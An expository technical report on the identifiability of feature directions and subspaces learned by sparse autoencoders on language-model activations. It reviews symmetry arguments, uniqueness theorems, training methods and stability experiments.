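# Identifiability of Feature Directions and Subspaces in Sparse Autoencoders

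## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what it means to identify a feature

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers. In a language model, each layer produces one such list, the activation vector h with d entries, for each token (a word or part of a word). Individual entries of h rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that these vectors are the features the first network uses, which might include one for French text and another for legal citations. Identifiability is the question of whether the data and the training objective determine which vectors belong in the collection, or whether a very different collection would do equally well.

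### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has one hidden layer of m units, its latents. The encoder, an m × d matrix E followed by a nonlinear function φ, computes the latent activations a. The decoder, a d × m matrix D, turns them back into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

a = φ(E(h − b) + c),  ĥ = Da + b

The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Column j of D is the decoder direction of latent j, and the activation aⱼ sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. The columns together form the dictionary, which usually has several times more columns than h has entries. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used 4,096 latents for the 768-dimensional activations of the small language model Pythia-160M, with 40 latents active on each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues,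 2024) trained 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². With more latents than dimensions that is far too easy a task, so the designer has to limit how many latents may be active. The older method sets φ to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant λ:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

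Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves that latent's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The L1 objective therefore comes with a constraint that every decoder direction has length one, as in Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes activations too small. For a single active latent whose correct coefficient is x, the loss (x − a)² + λa is smallest when the activation a equals x − λ/2.

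TopK avoids the shrinkage by setting the number of active latents directly:

a = TopK(E(h − b)),  loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The TopK function keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call it the most popular choice today. In practice the surviving activations are nearly always positive, as they are under ReLU, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents with opposite decoder directions.

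### The assumed model of activations

To ask whether an SAE has found the right directions one needs an account of what the right directions would be. The usual account is a generative model, which Dalili and Mahdavi write as

h = Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ + ξ

Each true feature i has a matrix Vᵢ with dᵢ perpendicular columns of length one. The vector zᵢ holds the feature's coordinates for the current input, and ξ is noise. At most s features are active at once, out of a far larger number F. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of a unit vector from one and a unit vector from another is at most a small number μ. To recover whole features, Dalili and Mahdavi also assume s < ½(1 + 1/μ), which allows up to five active features when μ is 0.1 and up to fifty when μ is 0.01.

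When dᵢ = 1, a feature is a single direction, and if this holds for every feature, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis, h = Az with a sparse z. But dᵢ can be larger. Dalili and Mahdavi projected activations from layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B and found that those for the names of the months lie on a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changed which month the model predicted. The ring is a curve, but it spans a plane, so the feature subspace has dimension two.

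A layer with d dimensions can represent at most d features in perpendicular directions. In superposition, it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this in a tiny network that had to compress five input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This false reading, called interference, does little harm overall because sparse features are seldom active together. The number of almost perpendicular directions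 grows exponentially with d, so larger layers can fit many more features with little interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the general pattern in the same toy model with equally important features. The represented features can stay perpendicular until they outnumber the hidden dimensions, after which they have to overlap.

We don't yet know whether real networks contain true features in this sense. Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining the word "feature". They intuitively saw *cat* and *car* as features, and *cat + car* and *cat − car* as mixtures of features, but linear algebra doesn't favor either pair because both span the same plane. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) treat the existence of true features as a hypothesis with testable consequences. They prove that the features are unique under stated conditions, but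 acknowledge that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Identifiable up to what?

No method can recover a dictionary in every detail, if only because nothing in the data says which latent should be number one. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, build this into their definition. Take all the parameter settings that minimise the training loss on unlimited data. The representation is identifiable up to a given group of transformations if, for any two of those settings, some member of the group carries one representation into the other (the authors also define a version that tolerates a small error). The definition has no content until one names the group. For a dictionary the candidates are changes of the form D → DA, with the latent activations changing by A⁻¹ to compensate:

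| Change | Form of A | What stays determined |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Permutation matrix | Every direction; only the numbering changes |
| Sign and scale | Diagonal, no zeros on the diagonal | The line along which each direction lies |
| Rotation within a subspace | Orthogonal matrix acting on one feature's columns | The subspace, and lengths and angles inside it |
| Any invertible mixing | Any invertible matrix | Only the span of all the columns |

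Single latents can still be named if they are identified only up to reordering and rescaling. An unknown rotation (in this report, any orthogonal matrix, including reflections) generally prevents this. In the month plane, any two perpendicular axes describe the ring equally well, so there is no reason to expect one of them to point at January. The generative model already allows this freedom, since Vᵢzᵢ = (VᵢQ)(Qᵀzᵢ) for every orthogonal Q. For a feature of two or more dimensions, then, only the subspace can be identified, unless the distribution of zᵢ singles out particular axes. An unknown invertible mixing is worse still, because it can stretch and shear the coordinates, so it is no longer meaningful to say that two inputs lie equally far from the origin.

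### Agreement, truth and readability

People often conflate three claims about a learned direction: that two training runs both produce it, that it equals a true feature, and that a person can interpret it.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and a match with the ground truth structural identifiability. If every run is guaranteed to recover the true features, the runs must agree, but runs can also agree without recovering them. Suppose two true features always occur together in the training text, in the same proportion. No amount of such data can separate them, and every run may settle on the same direction, the sum of the two. Agreement can still be tested on a real network, where the true features are unknown. If two runs return different candidates for the same mechanism, they cannot both be right.

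Agreement between sparse autoencoders involves both their dictionaries and their activations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well yet activate different latents on the same input. A stable set of directions therefore does not guarantee that a particular sentence will always be described by the same latents.

Readability is the weakest evidence of the three, though people look at it first. The usual automated check has a language model write an explanation of when a latent is active, then scores how well the explanation predicts the activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran checks of this kind on SAEs for Pythia models with randomly initialised weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores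 were similar to those for trained models. Presumably enough of the text's structure survives a random network to give some latents a simple description. A good average score is therefore not enough to establish that an SAE has found what the network computes with. Because the result concerns aggregate scores, it does not show that any particular readable latent is spurious. A true feature also need not be readable. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding model that might rely on a chemical structure no human has yet noticed.

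### What reconstruction fixes in a linear autoencoder

Take away the nonlinear function and the sparsity, and what is left is a linear autoencoder, ĥ = DEh, with r latents and r smaller than d. Put the activations, with their mean subtracted, into the columns of a matrix H. Training minimises ‖H − DEH‖², the sum of all squared errors. Now choose any invertible r × r matrix A:

DE = (DA)(A⁻¹E)

The decoder DA and the encoder A⁻¹E give the same reconstruction of every input as D and E. The loss depends only on the product DE, so it is also unchanged. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) starts from this symmetry. A classical theorem shows that the best product is the projector onto the subspace spanned by the r directions along which the data vary most, the principal directions of principal component analysis (PCA). Training finds this subspace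 but not the principal directions, because the columns of D can be any basis of the subspace.

A projector is the matrix P that maps each vector to the nearest point of a subspace. If the columns of V are perpendicular, have length one and span the subspace, then P = VVᵀ. For the horizontal plane in three dimensions, with the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the projector keeps the first two coordinates of a vector and sets the third to zero. In this basis, the point (3, 1, 0) has latent coordinates 3 and 1. Rotating the basis by 45° within the plane, to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0), changes the latent coordinates of the same point to 2.83 and −1.41. The projector stays the same because (VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ, where Q is the rotation matrix. Projectors are therefore the natural objects to compare when only a subspace is identifiable.

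Singular values describe the shape of a matrix in a similarly basis-free way. A 2 × 2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, and the left singular vectors are the directions of those axes. Suppose D has columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its ellipse has half-axes of 2 and 1 along the coordinate axes. If we replace D with DQ, where Q is a rotation by 45°, the columns become (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). The ellipse and its axes stay the same, because Q rotates the circle onto itself before D acts. If both singular values were 2, the ellipse would be a circle, which has no unique axes.

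### Weight decay narrows the mixing to rotations

Most practitioners add weight decay, a penalty on the squared entries of the weights: λ(‖D‖² + ‖E‖²). It has a surprisingly large effect on identifiability. The case of one latent and one-dimensional data shows why. Without weight decay every pair of weights whose product is 1 is optimal: 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Let the squared data sum to 4 and set λ = 1. Kunin and colleagues show that the optimal product drops to 1 − λ/4 = 0.75 and that the two weights must be equal, so both are 0.87 or both are −0.87. A whole curve of solutions has shrunk to two points that differ in sign. (With λ above 4 both weights go to zero, and the network learns nothing.)

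With more latents, Kunin and colleagues prove that weight decay forces the encoder to equal the transposed decoder, E = Dᵀ, wherever training can come to rest. Start from such a solution and mix the latents by A. The reconstruction stays the same, and the penalty, leaving out the factor λ, becomes

‖DA‖² + ‖A⁻¹Dᵀ‖² = tr(DᵀD(M + M⁻¹)),  where M = AAᵀ

and tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. For every eigenvalue t of M, the matrix M + M⁻¹ has the eigenvalue t + 1/t, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only at t = 1. When the columns of D are independent, the penalty is therefore smallest exactly when AAᵀ is the identity, which is to say when A is a rotation. For ten latents this cuts the free parameters among equally good solutions from 100 to 45.

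The remaining solutions all have the form

D = U(I − λΣ⁻²)^½ Oᵀ,  E = Dᵀ

where the columns of U are the principal directions, Σ holds the corresponding singular values σᵢ of the data, and O is an arbitrary rotation. Because O acts from the right, it leaves the left singular vectors of D alone, just as Q left the ellipse alone. Anyone can therefore recover the principal directions, up to sign, by computing the singular vectors of the trained decoder. Two conditions apply: the variances along the directions must differ, and each σᵢ² must exceed λ. The columns of D, which are the decoder directions proper, remain arbitrary.

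The theorem grew out of an earlier claim by Plaut that an ordinary linear autoencoder yields the principal directions in this way. The symmetry under A rules this out, but Kunin and colleagues found that Plaut's code used weight decay. Their own experiment used a 20 × 20 data matrix with singular values 1 to 20, ten latents and λ = 10. After training, the singular vectors of the product DE matched the principal directions only when weight decay was on.

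So the principal directions are identifiable, but they need not be the true features. For example, two features might lie 60° apart in a plane, with uncorrelated coefficients of equal variance. The direction of greatest variance then runs midway between them, with 1.5 times the variance of either coefficient. The other principal direction is perpendicular to it, with 0.5 times that variance. Because the two variances differ, every run with sufficiently small weight decay gives the same two singular vectors, and neither is a feature. PCA returns at most d directions, all perpendicular, so it cannot return all the features under superposition.

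### From the linear case to real SAEs

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use the linear autoencoder to explain a result from actual SAEs. They trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and adapted an SAE to each generation. The adapted SAEs largely regained their reconstruction quality. Linear classifiers that read all the latents also recovered, but classifiers restricted to the few best latents did not. A rotation of the latents would produce this pattern, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation if it has access to every coordinate but not if it has access to only two. They claim only that the linear autoencoder argument makes such a loss possible. Nobody has shown that a rotation occurred in Pythia, and in the larger model Gemma-2-2B the effects varied with layer and metric.

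The linear argument does not fully carry over to a real SAE. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it cannot produce the coordinates 2.83 and −1.41 from the example above. Mixing all the latents would also turn a vector with 40 non-zero entries into one with thousands. For a ReLU encoder, the only mixings that pass through the nonlinearity intact are reorderings and positive rescalings, so other mixings no longer turn one solution into another. An entirely different encoder and decoder could still reach the same loss, however, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) stresses that many dictionaries can reproduce the same data when latents outnumber dimensions. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE has one active latent per input and its dictionary can grow without limit. The SAE can then place a decoder direction wherever an activation might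 fall, which makes its reconstruction perfect and its activations as sparse as possible but leaves the dictionary with no structure. Sparsity therefore helps to identify features only in combination with conditions on the dictionary and the data.

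## When sparsity determines the individual directions

Rotating the latents doesn't change a linear autoencoder's loss, but it usually changes the number of non-zero coefficients, which sparsity restricts. For example, three points that lie on two axes can be described by their coefficients on those axes or in the basis (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), which is the same pair of axes turned by 45°.

| Point | On the axes | Sum of absolute values | In the turned basis | Sum of absolute values |
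|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0 | 3 | 2.12, −2.12 | 4.24 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 2 | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (−1, 0) | −1, 0 | 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1.41 |

Both bases reproduce the points perfectly, but the turned basis needs two active coefficients where the axes need one, and its L1 penalty is 41% higher. If only one coefficient may be active, the turned basis's best approximation of the point (3, 0) is (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 4.5. A 90° turn changes neither the number of active coefficients nor the L1 penalty, because it only swaps the axes and flips a sign.

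Whether sparsity determines the individual directions depends as much on the data as on the penalty. If the points were spread evenly around a circle, almost all of them would need two coefficients in any basis, and the average L1 penalty would be the same for every rotation of the basis.

### The classical uniqueness result

When each input has one active feature, the data lie on separate lines, and each line gives a feature's direction. With two active features per input, the data lie on planes. Suppose there are three independent features. Each pair spans a plane, and any two of these planes meet along the line of the feature they share. A rival dictionary with two active directions per input must cover the same points with its own planes. A plane that differs from a data plane meets it only in a line, and a few lines can't cover points that fill a plane. Every data plane must therefore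 also be a plane of the rival, so the rival's planes meet along the same lines, and it contains the same three directions up to order, sign and scale.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved general results of this kind. They give conditions under which the sparse codes (the coefficient vectors) and the dictionary are unique up to such harmless symmetries, and they bound the number of samples needed. Under those conditions, any learning algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit must have found the original dictionary.

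Uniqueness requires conditions on both the dictionary and the data. The dictionary must never produce the same vector from two different codes with at most k active entries, which is equivalent to every set of 2k columns being linearly independent. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions, described above, satisfies this for k = 1 because no two corners lie on the same line through the origin. It fails for k = 2 because any two corners span the whole plane, so if coefficients may be negative, a typical point can be written with ten different codes that each have two active entries.

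The data must contain the features in enough different combinations, with enough variety within each combination. Peng and colleagues call their version of this condition richness. It requires that, for every set of k features, the codes that use exactly that set do not all fit into finitely many smaller subspaces. In the example with planes, the points in each plane must not all lie on a few lines.

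No language model training set comes close to containing every combination of active latents. An SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, has about 10⁹⁶ possible combinations, and a typical training run for an SAE of this size has a few hundred million tokens. A theorem that applies to real SAEs can therefore rely only on the combinations that occur in the data.

### Restricted isometry

Linear independence is a yes-or-no property. Real activations never fit the model exactly, so one also needs to know how close the columns come to being dependent. The restricted isometry property measures this. A dictionary D with columns of length one has the property at level δ if

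(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code a with at most k non-zero entries. In words, a sparse code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length. For two columns with cosine c, the smallest possible δ is |c|. It is 0.5 for two features 60° apart. For a direction and its exact opposite it is 1, which makes the lower bound useless, since adding equal amounts of the two gives zero.

One can compare two codes a and a′ by applying the property to their difference, which can have up to 2k non-zero entries. If their reconstructions differ by at most e, the codes differ by at most e/√(1 − δ). This argument uses only the left-hand inequality, which is the only half that Peng and colleagues assume.

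Testing the property on every combination of columns is infeasible for a dictionary of realistic size. Cosines between pairs are easy to compute, and the condition s < ½(1 + 1/μ) from the generative model, where μ is the largest absolute cosine, guarantees that any 2s single-direction features are independent. But when 4,096 directions share 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair has an absolute cosine of at least 0.0325. The condition then covers at most 15 active latents, well short of the usual 40. The 40-sparse codes may still be unique, but pairwise cosines are not enough to prove it.

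### When the number of features is unknown

The classical results compare dictionaries of the same size. An SAE user picks the number of latents without knowing how many features there are. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, therefore allow the rival dictionary to have any size. They write each activation vector as a sum of features vᵢ with non-negative coefficients, scaled so that each code has length one, and assume:

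- Each input has at most s active features, where s stays bounded as the total number F grows.
- When a feature is active, its average coefficient does not shrink towards zero.
- Features seldom occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature is far below 1/√F.
- The cosine between any two features tends to zero as F grows.

Under these conditions, the data have a minimal set of features. In any other dictionary that reproduces the data exactly and meets the same conditions, the directions fall into F separate groups, and some non-negative combination of the directions in group i points almost exactly along vᵢ. If the other dictionary also has F directions, each group has one member and the directions in the two dictionaries match almost exactly. If it has more, it must split some features across several directions. Chen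 and colleagues use this result to explain feature splitting, the common observation that a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

The key step of the proof shows that the matrix of coefficients is nearly invertible, so one can recover each feature from a suitable linear combination of data points. Averaging all inputs that contain vᵢ roughly illustrates why. That feature contributes to every input, while the other contributions spread thinly over many nearly perpendicular directions and add up to little.

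The theorem seems to establish less about splitting than the definition suggests, because its conditions exclude split dictionaries from the comparison, at least in two simple cases. Suppose another dictionary replaces vᵢ with two vectors. If they are nearly parallel, they violate the condition on cosines. If they are nearly perpendicular and add up to vᵢ, they must always be active together, which violates the condition on co-occurrence.

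The co-occurrence condition is also strict. With 10,000 features, each feature in every pair must be active in less than 1% of the cases where the other is active. A jazz feature that is active only when a music feature is active violates this condition, because the music feature is active in 100% of the jazz feature's cases.

Peng and colleagues do not need a numerical limit on co-occurrence, but they assume exact reconstruction and the full richness condition. They compare the true dictionary, which has F features and at most s active, with alternatives that differ in both numbers. An alternative that reproduces every activation vector must use at least s directions on some input, and at least 2s if it has fewer than F directions in total. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person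 has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The theorem allows dictionaries with more than F directions that use s or more at a time, so it does not rule out every form of splitting.

### Training with a target activation frequency

Even a unique dictionary may be hard to find. Chen and colleagues propose a training method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), that directly controls how often each latent is active. Each latent has a bias, a constant added before the nonlinear function, and a lower bias makes the latent active less often. Every 50 gradient steps, GBA lowers the bias of any latent that is active more often than its target frequency and raises the bias of any latent that is active on fewer than one input in a million. Gradient descent trains all other parameters on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. The latents are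 divided into groups, ten by default, with targets ranging from 10% down to 0.1% of inputs, so that different latents suit common and rare features.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version recovers the features. This version has one group, fixed biases, features drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and latents so weakly coupled that each learns on its own. If the features are about equally common, their coefficients are large enough, and the biases lie in a suitable range, then with high probability at least one latent aligns almost perfectly with each feature after a bounded number of steps. However, the proof requires a very large SAE, with about a million latents per feature for a target frequency of 1% and three equally strong features per input.

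In simulations, a few latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to coupling between latents, which the proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, and the other latents no longer move towards it. The simulations also supported the co-occurrence condition. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

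Chen and colleagues then trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nobody knows this model's true features, so they could measure only reconstruction, sparsity and agreement between random seeds. GBA roughly matched TopK on reconstruction at equal sparsity, and its latents agreed better across seeds. But SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty agreed better still in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by how strongly or how selectively they activate. So on a real model, GBA has no clear advantage in consistency over L1 training, even though L1 training lacks GBA's recovery proof.

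### Dictionaries smaller than the set of features

A language model may have more features than any SAE has latents. Peng and colleagues address this case with what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

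where C is a constant that does not grow with m or F. The SAE must use the right number of active latents, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible. The data also have to be well behaved: no feature may always accompany another, and the coefficients of the active features must fill out their whole range. The proof resembles the argument with crossing planes. A good enough dictionary must reproduce the subspace of every common combination of features, and the intersections of these subspaces isolate the single features.

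If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only like √m, so doubling that number requires an SAE four times as large. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of features in simulations than the bound guarantees, and they think it is far from tight.

Hierarchies need separate treatment, since a parent feature always accompanies its child. Suppose feature j (jazz) is active only when feature i (music) is. Then, for any λ ≥ 0,

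zᵢvᵢ + zⱼvⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)vᵢ + zⱼ(vⱼ − λvᵢ)

The right-hand side replaces the jazz direction with jazz minus some amount of music. The coefficients remain non-negative, and each is non-zero on exactly the same inputs as before, so the number of active coefficients is unchanged. The data therefore determine when parent and child are active but do not determine the child's direction. For this reason, Peng and colleagues' theorem on hierarchies guarantees only that a large enough SAE has latents active at the right times. This matters when steering a model by adding a decoder direction to its activations, because the direction might contain an arbitrary amount of the parent.

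If the recovery principle holds, common features found by a small SAE should persist in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both sets of text. Both predictions can be tested without knowing the features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a counterpart in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for the principal directions of the same data. A match meant a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 45°. This threshold is far above chance in 3,072 or more dimensions, but it is loose for claiming that both directions equal the same feature.

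Another test used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, where the right answer is known. SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents identified the categories best at every level. In some cases, such as texts beginning with "a", the parent feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned at still larger sizes. This dip vanished when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest, so the sparsity setting may have caused it. These results make it harder to dismiss SAE directions as accidents of dictionary size or training text. They don't establish that the persistent directions are true features, because a bias common to all SAEs would also persist.

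### When two trained SAEs must agree

The true features play no part in the main theorem of *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Nelson and colleagues ask when two SAEs trained on the same distribution must have nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. Call the set of latents active on an input its support. The theorem requires of both SAEs that

1. restricted isometry holds, at some level δ below 1, on the union of any two supports that occur in the data;
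2. for every latent, some pair of inputs has that latent in common and no other;
3. the k coefficients within each support vary independently enough to fill a region of positive volume;
4. the reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, where ε is small.

The first condition, approximate restricted isometry, ignores the astronomically many combinations that never occur. The theorem concludes that one can match the latents of the two SAEs one to one, with a sign sᵢ for each pair, so that matched directions satisfy

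‖dᵢ − sᵢd′ᵢ‖ ≤ 2(1 + 2/α)η,  η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),  α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ, and ζ measures how widely the coefficients vary within a support. The difference between matched codes is also at most proportional to ε. The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The proof matches supports first and then latents. Each support S of the first SAE spans a k-dimensional subspace. The proof picks k inputs that have support S in the first SAE, with widely varying coefficients, and share a support T in the second. Such inputs exist because the second SAE's finitely many supports cover a region of positive volume, so at least one of them covers a part with positive volume. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so the subspaces of S and T nearly coincide.

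Next take two supports, S₁ and S₂, that share only latent i, and let T₁ and T₂ be their counterparts in the second SAE. The direction dᵢ lies close to the subspaces of both T₁ and T₂. If T₁ and T₂ had no latent in common, restricted isometry would keep their subspaces too far apart for this. If they had two or more in common, their subspaces would share a direction perpendicular to dᵢ. That direction would lie close to the subspaces of both S₁ and S₂, which is impossible because those subspaces meet only along dᵢ. So T₁ and T₂ share exactly one latent, the partner of i. The remaining steps are to show that other choices of S₁ and S₂ give the same partner and that no two latents have the same one.

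The published proof also assumed that the codes are least-squares optimal, meaning that no other coefficients on the same active latents would reconstruct the input better. An ordinary SAE encoder computes its activations in a single pass, which does not guarantee this optimality. Nelson and colleagues later formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found that the bounds hold without the assumption. They also found that the original third condition did not guarantee that the k varied inputs share a support in the second SAE. The condition above is the corrected version. The Lean proof covers the matching argument and the error bounds but not the derivation of suitably varied inputs from the third condition.

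The theorem is far from certifying a real SAE. With k = 40 and inputs of length one, its limit on ε is about 0.007, even for a perfectly conditioned dictionary with δ = 0. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of properties worth improving.

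### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard TopK SAE, the first of which was to allow negative activations by keeping the k entries largest in absolute value (AbsTopK). This removes the need for pairs of opposite directions, which violate restricted isometry whenever the union of two supports contains both.

Second, they added a penalty on poorly conditioned sets of latents. For each input, the penalty takes the 2k latents with the largest values before sparsification, sums the squared cosines between each latent and the others, and averages these sums over the set. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average is about 0.10. On Pythia, the penalty lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114, so the directions became almost as spread out as random ones. AbsTopK with this penalty is called the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.

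The third change, in a variant called iSAE-ME, is an encoder that refines the code in five steps. Each step feeds the previous code back through a learned matrix, so the encoder can correct for overlap between directions, which a single pass handles poorly.

To measure stability, Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs from different random seeds and matched their latents. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data in the table come from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

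| Model | Synthetic: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full recipe works almost perfectly on the synthetic data, but part of the first improvement comes from how the data were generated. The true coefficients could be negative, so a TopK SAE needed 8,192 latents to represent the 4,096 features but had only 4,096.

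On Pythia, no variant improves every measure. Allowing negative activations improves stability the most but slightly worsens reconstruction. Adding the penalty then reverses some of the stability gain. The multistep encoder has the lowest error, but its dictionaries and supports agree slightly less than those of the plain TopK SAE. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty raises code overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, and the multistep encoder reduces it to 0.356.

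The penalty may still work as the theory predicts. When Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that uses the dictionary without a trained encoder, the penalty raised overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. The better-conditioned dictionary made these codes easier to reproduce but didn't help the trained encoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle.

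### What one can check on a language model

Reconstruction error, the cosines between decoder directions, and the rate at which any two latents are active together are all easy to measure. One can also search the data for pairs of inputs that share a single latent. Restricted isometry is harder to check, even for only the supports that occur. One can sample pairs of inputs and compute δ for the union of their supports, but the theorem needs a bound for every such pair. The average in the iSAE penalty can be modest even when δ is large. For example, for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical deviation from perfect isometry is about 0.32, but the largest is about 0.75.

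The requirement that coefficients fill a region of positive volume is even harder to test. Nelson and colleagues argue informally that it would fail only in pathological cases, such as when the SAE uses k latents to describe data that vary in fewer than k ways. That case may arise in practice, because a TopK SAE with k = 40 has to use 40 latents on every token, including tokens whose activations might vary in far fewer ways.

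All these checks concern the learned dictionary. Nobody has observed the true features, so we cannot directly check whether they are nearly perpendicular, how many are active at once or how often they occur together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on cosines is hard to verify on real data. Measuring the learned directions cannot replace that check. If an SAE merges two features that always occur together, the merged direction may be nearly perpendicular to all the others, and the measurements would not reveal the error.

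In principle, a uniqueness theorem could solve this problem, because it applies to any dictionary that reproduces the data, including a learned one. Suppose a learned dictionary reproduced every activation exactly and satisfied the conditions on independence and richness. Then any other exact dictionary of the same size and sparsity would have to be the same one, and if the true features formed such a dictionary, the SAE would have found them. But current SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so many dictionaries remain possible, and which one an SAE learns depends on the training objective. The dictionary with the lowest loss need not be the true one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies this optimum.

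## Why the trained optimum can miss the true features

A trained SAE can learn the wrong features even when the data have only one sparse explanation. The loss may be lower for the wrong dictionary, the encoder may be unable to compute the right code, or training may stop short of the best solution. Researchers can tell these causes apart by using small examples with known features.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

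Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, study activations h = Az, where the F columns of A are the true features and h has fewer than F dimensions. The coefficients in z are non-negative and independent, and each is zero with probability S. The SAE has no biases and no L1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder:

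a = ReLU(Eh),  ĥ = Eᵀa

The paper's central claim is that the loss is smallest at E = Aᵀ, up to reordering and unused latents. The SAE's directions would then be exactly the true features, but its code could still be wrong because overlapping features interfere with each other.

The examples from Cui and colleagues use three features in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the true coefficients are 0.7, 1 and 0.4. The last two features partly cancel, so the activation is h = (0.7, 0.6), and the encoder returns the coefficients 0.7, 0.6 and 0. The second feature has shrunk and is no longer the strongest, while the third has disappeared. Cui and colleagues call these failures feature shrinking and feature vanishing. Neither can be detected from the loss, since the reconstruction is perfect. No other method could do better from h alone, because the returned coefficients produce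 the same activation as the true ones and are sparser.

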